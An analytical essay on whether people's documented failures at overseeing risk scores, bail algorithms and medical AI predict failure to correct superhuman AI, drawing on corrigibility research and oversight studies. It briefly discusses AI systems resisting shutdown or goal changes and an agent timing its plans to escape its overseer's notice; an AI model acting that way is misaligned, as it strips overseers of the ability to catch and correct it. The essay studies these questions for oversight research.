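# Whether failed oversight of narrow algorithms predicts failed correction of superhuman AI

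## The argument and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Many governments require it where an algorithm helps to decide who gets bail, welfare or police protection, and AI companies promise it to their customers. Research has found that people who check an algorithm's output often let its errors through and sometimes overrule it when it is right. This might suggest that if people cannot reliably check a risk score, a right to stop or retrain an AI far more capable than they are would offer little protection. Whether that follows depends on why people fail at oversight now and on what changes once the system is better at the work than they are.

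Police in Spain use VioGén, an algorithm that estimates how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from her partner. An officer goes through 35 questions with her, and the software turns the answers into one of five risk levels, which largely determines how much protection she gets. Officers may overrule the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal history. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death.

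One case proves little about a system that has assessed hundreds of thousands of women. Spain's Interior Ministry credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. A Malaga judge interviewed in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* treats the score as one factor among several and sometimes grants orders to women with low ratings. The government nonetheless announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

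A different system in VioGén's place might outperform the judge at nearly everything she has to weigh, including the evidence, the law and the husband's likely conduct. It would also write a persuasive explanation of its conclusion. She would still have the authority to overrule it, but if a judge can go along with a bad score from a 35-item questionnaire, it is unclear how much that authority would help.

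An *overseer*, like this judge, is the person or body responsible for noticing a system's errors and acting on them. VioGén is a *narrow algorithm*, a system that does one kind of task. *Superhuman AI* means AI that outperforms its overseers at most of the work they must judge, and the *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the AI and its overseers. The same system could therefore be superhuman relative to a county clerk but not to a panel of specialists.

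A *right to correct* is the authority and practical ability to override, stop, modify or retrain an AI system. The practical ability is easy to overstate. OpenAI told users of its ChatGPT agent that they were "always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues in response that overseeing such agents is neither easy nor natural.

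*Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept or assist correction rather than resist it. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the notion in *Corrigibility*, a paper they presented at a 2015 workshop. According to its abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an AI system is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. Nayebi (2026) restates the 2015 paper's five requirements, the first and plainest of which is that the agent willingly shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button. *Human Control* (2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, a condition that matters because an AI could obey every instruction while influencing which instructions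 it gets.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a highly capable system of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that solving hard problems requires finding ways around obstacles, and that a programmer's restrictions are obstacles too. By contrast, *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a method for constructing goals under which AI systems accepted shutdown and changes to their goals in tests involving simple navigation puzzles and language models writing code.

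The inference from failed oversight does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. Even if the AI accepts every correction, its overseers have to know when to make one. And because the 2015 definition is based on what the creators *regard* as corrective, a corrigible AI would also go along with their mistaken corrections.

### Noticing an error and being able to act on it

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things an overseer needs: self-control, fitting intentions, causal power and epistemic access. The first two concern the overseer's character and state of mind. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. Someone with a malfunctioning stop button lacks causal power, however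 well she understands the machine. The judge in Seville had plenty of causal power but lacked, or did not use, the knowledge that the score was wrong. Corrigibility likewise secures causal power but does not add to epistemic access.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a related distinction between *control* and *oversight*. Control is operational, happens before or during a system's use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and works by detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid future ones. In this sense, a judge who reviews a score before ruling exercises control, while an auditor who reviews last year's rulings exercises oversight. The distinction is based on timing and organisational level, so it differs from the one between noticing and acting, but it helps to show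 how those two depend on each other. Manheim and Homewood argue that all oversight requires the ability to detect failures, and that oversight can prevent harm only through control. For example, an audit that uncovers a flaw cannot prevent further harm if nobody can change the software.

Most research on risk scores uses "oversight" for what others would call control. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, defines it as human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction, as when a judge uses a pretrial risk score. A right to correct is broader, because it covers both overriding one output and retraining the system after studying thousands of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction with a hospital example. A radiologist who fixes one AI-generated report works in real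 time, while a designer who watches for declining performance over many tasks, and eventually retrains the model, works on the system as a whole. So anyone who argues from risk scores to the retraining of superhuman AI is generalizing twice, from weak systems to strong ones and from judging single outputs to judging a long record of them.

### Counting an overseer's mistakes

Suppose 10 of a system's 100 decisions are bad. That share, 10%, is the *base rate*. An overseer looks at all 100 and does the following.

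| | Overseer stops it | Overseer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Good output | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

Her *hit rate*, the share of bad outputs she stops, is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Her *false-alarm rate*, the share of good outputs she stops, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Because there are nine times as many good outputs as bad ones, most of her interventions (9 out of 13) are mistakes, even though she rarely stops a good output.

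The 95% acceptance rate in Spain is, on its own, little evidence of how well officers caught errors. They overruled about five scores in every hundred. If those five were the only wrong scores, the officers corrected every error. If ten were wrong, they caught at most half of them and possibly none. The base rate of wrong scores is also hard to establish. About 14% of the women whom VioGén rated as low risk later reported further harm, but low risk does not mean no risk, and some of those scores may have been reasonable given what the police knew.

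An overseer can also raise her hit rate without getting better at the job, by stopping more outputs, good and bad alike. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that when a test of people who check AI work scores only hits, more suspicious checkers get higher scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in the overseer's role, illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. At those rates, an overseer would catch practically all ten bad outputs in the table and block 52 of the 90 good ones.

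Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, pulls skill and suspicion apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, distinguishing *sensitivity* (how well they tell errors from sound work) from *response bias* (how readily they report an error given the same evidence). The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

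where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the overseer in the table, d′ is about 1.03. Let her become warier, so that she stops 7 of the 10 bad outputs and 27 of the 90 good ones, and d′ comes to 1.05. She catches nearly twice as many errors with practically the same ability to recognise one.

The best-known reason for a low hit rate is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to automated output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces *omission* errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and *commission* errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system.

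*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both in an experiment where participants prescribed drugs using software that issued warnings. When the software failed to warn them, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without it. They also acted on false warnings. Overall, incorrect software support raised prescribing errors by 86.6%, while correct support cut them by 58.8%. Deferring to a system can therefore be reasonable, and the harm it does depends on how often the system is wrong.

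People also err in the other direction. Himmelreich (*Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026) argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so disregard an AI's advice when it would help them most. These errors appear in the table as false alarms.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the inference can take a definite form.

1. Overseers of narrow algorithms mostly fail. They miss many of the system's errors and override much of its sound advice.
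2. The causes of their failure persist, or get worse, when the system is superhuman.
3. Nothing new in the superhuman case makes up for those causes.
4. A right to correct that its holders cannot use competently is worth little.

Therefore a human right to correct superhuman AI would be worth little.

This argument is a reconstruction from writers who each hold part of it. Green defends something close to the first premise, based on a survey of policies and experiments. A forum essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes on to the second premise, arguing that accurate systems earn trust and trusting users are less likely to notice failures, so a more capable system is harder to supervise. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that each jump in capability requires more skill from overseers while taking away the practice they would need to develop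 it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give the fullest support for the second and third premises in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They trace how the overseer's task has grown. With a risk score, she checks a single output. With a chatbot, she has to evaluate open-ended text that often has no single right answer, and with an AI agent, she faces a long run of actions produced faster than she can meaningfully review them. They also argue that better tools may not solve this, because explanations rely on the mental capacities that heavy use of AI wears down, and can increase misplaced trust. Their subject is the agents of 2026, which people already struggle to supervise, so they provide a trend and some mechanisms relevant to superhuman AI, but no direct observation of it.

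The conclusion does not necessarily follow from any of this, and writers who share the first premise make different recommendations. Himmelreich wants decision makers in some settings to commit in advance to deferring to the AI. Green rejects both that and a general ban on algorithms, and wants agencies to justify each algorithm publicly before they adopt it. Mitchell and colleagues want to give overseers breaks, rotations, planted test errors and regular practice without AI.

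The fourth premise is a value judgment, and it is ambiguous. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. In a handover, people take over when the system breaks down or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they spot particular bad outputs. In what they call synergy, person and machine together can outperform either alone. An overseer might fall well short of synergy and still manage a handover. If "fail" in the first premise means falling short of synergy, while "cannot use competently" in the fourth means being no help at all, the argument switches from one standard to another.

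The overseer in the table stops four of the ten bad outputs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) counts oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Her oversight may meet that standard if the four errors she stops would have done more harm than her nine false alarms. The same trade-off appears in formal models of an AI that decides whether to let a person switch it off.

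### When one record predicts another

Together, the second and third premises form an extrapolation from cases that people have studied to one that nobody has. The extrapolation is sound only if the cause at work in the studied cases also operates in the new one and nothing there cancels it. For example, a man who cannot read the dosage on a medicine bottle without his glasses can expect trouble with the small print of a paper contract, because his eyesight is the same and paper does nothing to help. He would be wrong to expect the same trouble with the contract on his phone, where he can enlarge the text.

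A failure rate alone therefore predicts very little, because it doesn't show why oversight failed. In the Spanish case, The New York Times describes places where one officer has more than 100 victims to look after, police who are short of time and may not investigate fully, and women who held back information out of fear or shame. Those causes could explain why wrong scores go uncorrected, but none of them need be present when a well-staffed team oversees a superhuman AI. Trust that grows with a system's good record would carry over, since a superhuman AI would presumably have a very good record. Sterz and colleagues note an irony that would also carry over, which is that developers often build a system to overcome the shortcomings of human experts, and those same experts then become its overseers. That description fits superhuman AI by definition, though it fits some narrow algorithms only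 loosely.

If the extrapolation fails, its conclusion is unsupported but could still be true. Correction of superhuman AI could fail for reasons that never applied to risk scores. For example, Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to keep her from noticing problems.

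## Whether people fail to oversee narrow algorithms

The argument's first premise is that overseers of narrow algorithms mostly fail, missing many errors and overriding much sound advice. Many legislators have assumed the opposite. According to Gaube and colleagues, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include policing and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

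### What legislators expect of overseers

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were bills or enacted laws, and eight were policy guidance. The other ten concerned two disputed kinds of tool in the United States: criminal courts' risk scores and a score that helps child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Green sorted the documents by what the human is supposed to do.

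Twenty of these laws restrict decisions made *solely* by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which, with some exceptions, gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision when it affects them significantly. Green objects that these laws hardly apply to the cases people worry about. In most high-stakes settings, a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision, so it isn't solely automated. An agency that does automate fully can get around the rule by having an employee rubber-stamp the output. Many of these laws also let people request a human review, but people have to know about that right and use it after the harm has happened.

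Fourteen documents emphasise discretion. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's use of an algorithm is likely to have a high impact. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score, wrote that court staff should use their professional judgment and override the score where appropriate. This approach assumes that people who are free to overrule an algorithm will do so in the right cases, but Green argues that most research contradicts that assumption. Police in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the algorithm would release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

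The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the word, but Green finds that they generally use it to mean that the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information independently. Most overseers in high-stakes settings can already disagree, and they do it badly. Explanations and transparency are supposed to help them understand the algorithm, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and seeing inside a model made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Automation bias also undermines independent judgment, and in studies it has persisted even when researchers trained people and told them to verify the system's output.

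Green's second complaint is that requiring human oversight makes it easier to adopt algorithms that nobody should be using. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence cannot improve one, so the court's condition removed the reason for having it. The requirement also gives agencies someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief faulted the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

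Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency that wants the algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners concerned, that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Some uses would be banned however well the algorithm performed. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency could rely mostly on the algorithm, and if the reverse is true, people would decide alone. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments can use it. After adoption, the agency would have to monitor how its staff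 used the algorithm.

Green calls this *institutional oversight*. It would make little sense if people always failed, because no agency could then produce the evidence he asks for. He treats the limit of what better design could achieve as an open empirical question, although he doubts that training and design could remove the problem.

His 41 documents show what policymakers expect. To argue that this expectation is wrong, he cites separate experiments and field studies without pooling their results. At least one of them is evidence against his claim, because child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Any estimate of how badly people oversee algorithms therefore has to come from the studies themselves.

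### Accepting bad advice

Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one need opposite remedies, though writers often treat them as a single "failure of oversight". People who defer too much should become more suspicious, while people who override too much should become less so. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject the information a system gives them.

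The clearest figures on bad advice come from mammography. Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks using categories known as BI-RADS. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

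| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column approximates the hit rate but may be too low, because a radiologist could reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one. The middle column gives the false-alarm rate, because a radiologist who errs when the suggestion is right has rejected good advice. This happened about 20% of the time among the inexperienced and 18% among the very experienced. From these figures, d′, which measures how well an overseer tells errors from sound work, is at least 0.8 for the very experienced and at least 0.2 for the moderately experienced. It is about zero for the inexperienced, who rejected right suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

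A second mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, produced a similar pattern. Participants had a 78% chance of making a correct diagnosis when they consulted a correct suggestion, and a 72% chance of making an incorrect diagnosis when they consulted an incorrect suggestion. But experience made no significant difference in this experiment, so the better performance of experienced participants in the first may not hold generally.

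Both experiments support the first half of the premise. Wrong suggestions led trained specialists to make mistakes on a task they do for a living, though they could see the image throughout, so access to the evidence was not enough to make them reliable overseers. Still, the very experienced group in the first experiment corrected nearly half of the errors, even after the researchers had deliberately built up their trust.

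### Overriding good advice

Much of the evidence on the opposite failure comes from courts, because judges often overrule risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants before trial while limiting how many would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

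It is hard to tell whether those overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a defendant who stayed in jail would have done outside. A judge who releases more people will also see more of them get into trouble, even if she chooses them well, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. She had detained some of those 80, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate what similar people detained by strict judges would have done.

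On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Random overriding stops good and bad recommendations at the same rate, so it has a d′ of zero. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for apparently similar defendants, but seem to have made better use of information it did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight than the other judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and much less to demographic factors such as race.

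This is strong evidence for the second half of the premise because it covers real decisions by professionals over more than three years. But it comes from a particular way of working, in which the judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. The judge agreed with the score somewhat more often after seeing it, but the decisions did not measurably improve. Replacing the judge with the score would have led to worse decisions, because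 more people who would not have been arrested again would have had to post cash bail.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only skill at picking out risky defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not remove differences in strictness, and the Wisconsin score was stricter than the judge. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore be leniency, which signal detection theory treats as response bias rather than sensitivity. How much leniency is worth depends on one's values. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, the data did not favour either.

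People may also override a good prediction because of their values rather than by mistake. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied what happened when courts introduced risk scores into sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had other goals as well. In simulations, following the recommendations strictly would have sent fewer people to prison but given young defendants longer sentences. A judge who overrules the score in such a case because she regards youth as a reason for mercy is disagreeing with the recommendation, not misreading the score.

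In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, whereas growing deference would have led them to use the scores more. The judges' failure was thus nearly the opposite of the radiologists', and only the radiologists' failure can be called "automation bias".

### What happens on average

A single study's results depend heavily on its task and participants. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of these experiments resemble the overseer's job.

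Their measure, Hedges' g, expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If only accuracy on the task had mattered, using the stronger partner alone would have been better on average.

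The average combines gains and losses. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
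|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This hypothesis would explain the split, but the pooled data cannot confirm it.

For the larger argument, the split matters more than the average. Superhuman AI is by definition better than people, so it belongs with the hotel reviews. The bird images show that people can add something to an AI's judgment, but only while the AI is the weaker partner. These experiments can't tell us how large the loss would be with superhuman AI. In cases like the hotel reviews, the AI was better than people at one task, often by a modest margin, and a difference between two groups of experiments does not reveal whether the loss grows, shrinks or levels off as the margin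 widens.

It is also unclear how stable these results are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the overall loss in the 2024 analysis disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are included, a possible sign that the problem was fading as AI improved or as researchers learned to combine it with people. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger and later analysis, suggests otherwise. It used AI agents to find, read and extract data from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone and could contribute to the second figure, and the researchers' own checks on the agents' work were small.

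The newer analysis gives less support to the encouraging finding that adding AI helps when people are the stronger partner. In that case, beating the better of the two means beating people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. The earlier gain may therefore have been specific to the systems and tasks studied at the time.

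They also found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, which the 2024 analysis had not found. This may not count against Green's pessimism about explanations, although it seems to. If the AI is usually right, explanations that persuade people to follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if people become worse at noticing when the AI is wrong.

### Whether "mostly fail" is fair

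Helping with a decision is therefore different from catching an error, and most of the pooled evidence is about helping with decisions. In the hotel review task, the AI alone classified 73 of every 100 reviews correctly. When people made the final decision, 69 were classified correctly. Each review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI always turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. People must therefore have changed four more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right, but these totals don't show how many of the AI's 27 errors they corrected.

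They could have done that by correcting none of the algorithm's mistakes and introducing four, which would give them a hit rate of zero and make them useless as overseers. Or they could have corrected 15 and introduced 19, for a hit rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. The combination is 69% accurate either way, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two groups. If every mistake is equally harmful, both groups do the same harm. But if the mistakes people correct are much more serious than the ones they introduce, the second group could be well worth employing.

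When people and AI together do worse than AI alone, they fall short of synergy, the most demanding of the three standards that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. That result doesn't show how well they detect errors, which is the middle standard. The mammography experiments measure error detection directly, because they separate right suggestions from wrong ones. None of the court or mammography studies tests whether people can take over from a system that has broken down, although a right to stop an AI system would cover that situation.

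The choice of tasks also limits what we can conclude from the record. About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people picked from a fixed set of options, and combining people and AI harmed performance on those tasks (g = −0.27). When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), though too uncertain to rule out no effect. Overseeing a very capable AI would probably involve open-ended work that neither kind of task represents well, such as reading a long plan and deciding whether to allow it. Results also varied so widely across the experiments that the average describes few of them well.

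Experimenters also choose how often the AI is wrong. In the first mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed six radiologists 90 chest X-rays with sham AI results, 12 of which (about 13%) were wrong. It is hard to tell which way this biases the findings. Radiologists might quickly lose faith in a real product that was wrong nearly a third of the time, and then they would catch more of its errors than the experiment suggests. They might also stop looking for errors in a product that was almost always right.

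Selective publication probably does not explain the poor results. Journals usually prefer successes, so selection would probably exaggerate how well people and AI work together, and the 2024 analysis found no sign of such a bias. However, the analysis could include only tasks that people and AI can each attempt alone. This excluded tasks that neither could manage without the other, where cooperation might help most.

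"Mostly fail" is accurate for the bail judges whose overrides did no better than chance, and for the less experienced radiologists. It is too strong for the very experienced radiologists, who corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions, and it does not fit the judge in Dane County. The studies support the weaker premise that overseers of narrow algorithms often miss errors and often override good advice, and that their involvement tends to lower accuracy when the algorithm is better at the task than they are. Most of the argument about superhuman AI still works with this premise, because superhuman AI would be better at the task than its overseers.

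These overseers all judged one case at a time. In the bail study, the economists carried out a second kind of oversight by examining many judges' decisions together. No judge could have known from the bench that her overrides were making things worse, because she saw only her own cases and never learned what the people she detained would have done if released. With nearly 38,000 cases and several years of arrest records, the economists could estimate which judges were doing harm and how much. A court with those results could restrict overrides, retrain the judges or change the algorithm. This review worked even though most of the individual checks had failed, but it depended on outcomes that anyone could recognise, such as a missed court date or a new arrest.

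## Why overseers fail and which causes carry over

The inexperienced radiologists deferred too much to their system, while the bail judges overrode theirs too often. Their failures had different causes, so only some of these may operate when the system is superhuman. Causes that depend on the system being narrow should disappear, while those that depend on it being better at the task than its overseer should get worse. Causes that depend on neither, such as understaffing, will recur wherever the same conditions do.

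AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction, are an intermediate case between risk scores and superhuman AI. Coding agents are especially well documented. They read files, run commands and rewrite programs, and they often ask the user's permission before doing something risky. They handle a much wider range of work than a risk score does, but a competent user can still understand most of their individual actions.

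### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers knew about most of these causes long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where designers automated the work because they considered human operators unreliable. Automation removed the easy parts of the operators' job and made the hard parts harder. Operators were left with the tasks that designers could not automate, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

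An operator needs practice to take over, and she doesn't get it by watching. She also needs a sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to respond quickly to a failure has no time for that. Watching is also difficult, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

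Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most investment in operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remained.

### Deferring to a better system

People tend to go along with a system they think knows better than they do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI that suggested labels for data. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. Early experience with a system also strongly shapes how people treat it later, which may be one reason the inexperienced radiologists followed so many wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones.

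Deference depends on what overseers believe, so they also defer to systems that are no better than they are. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

With superhuman AI, the belief would be true. Suppose an overseer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right 90% of the time, the two disagree in 14% of cases, and she is right in about two-thirds of those. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, they disagree in about 5% of cases, and she is right in only about 2% of those. She would then do a lot of damage by always insisting on her own answer, though always deferring would let through all of the system's errors.

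It is therefore reasonable for the overseer to defer to the second system, and training her to trust her own judgment would make the results worse. To do better, she would need to know which disagreements to press. This cause of failure clearly gets worse as the capability gap grows.

### Missing rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

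Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them worked under conditions similar to Wolfe's.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% |

In each row, d′ is about 3.7, so the participants could still tell a tool from a toy equally well but had become less ready to report a tool. The other half could press a key to take back their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the tools even when tools were rarest. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had answered too quickly. The participants spent less than three seconds on an average image, so that explanation may not apply to slower work. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026),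 in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention instead.

Experts doing their normal jobs also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. They knew that the session was part of a study, so rarity was not the only difference. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

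The effect can be much larger when a particular kind of target almost never appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

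Suppose that a system improves from 100 errors per 1,000 outputs to 1 per 1,000. Assume that its overseer catches 81% of errors before the improvement, the same hit rate as Fleck and Mitroff's participants when 10% of images had a tool. Afterwards she catches 27%, the same as the players looking for the rarest items. Assume also that she wrongly stops 1% of good outputs both before and after. The table shows the results over 10,000 outputs.

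| | 10 errors per 100 | 1 error per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Errors she stops | 810 | about 3 |
| Errors that get through | 190 | about 7 |
| Good outputs she stops | 90 | about 100 |

The overseer's hit rate has fallen by two-thirds, but far fewer errors get through. The improved system would do more harm than the old one only if each remaining error did more than about 26 times as much damage, or if the system handled more than about 26 times as many cases. Either could happen, since people tend to give a better system more work and more important work.

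But she now contributes almost nothing herself. About 90% of her interventions used to be correct, and now fewer than 3% are. If she notices this, she has good reason to intervene even less, which would lower her hit rate again.

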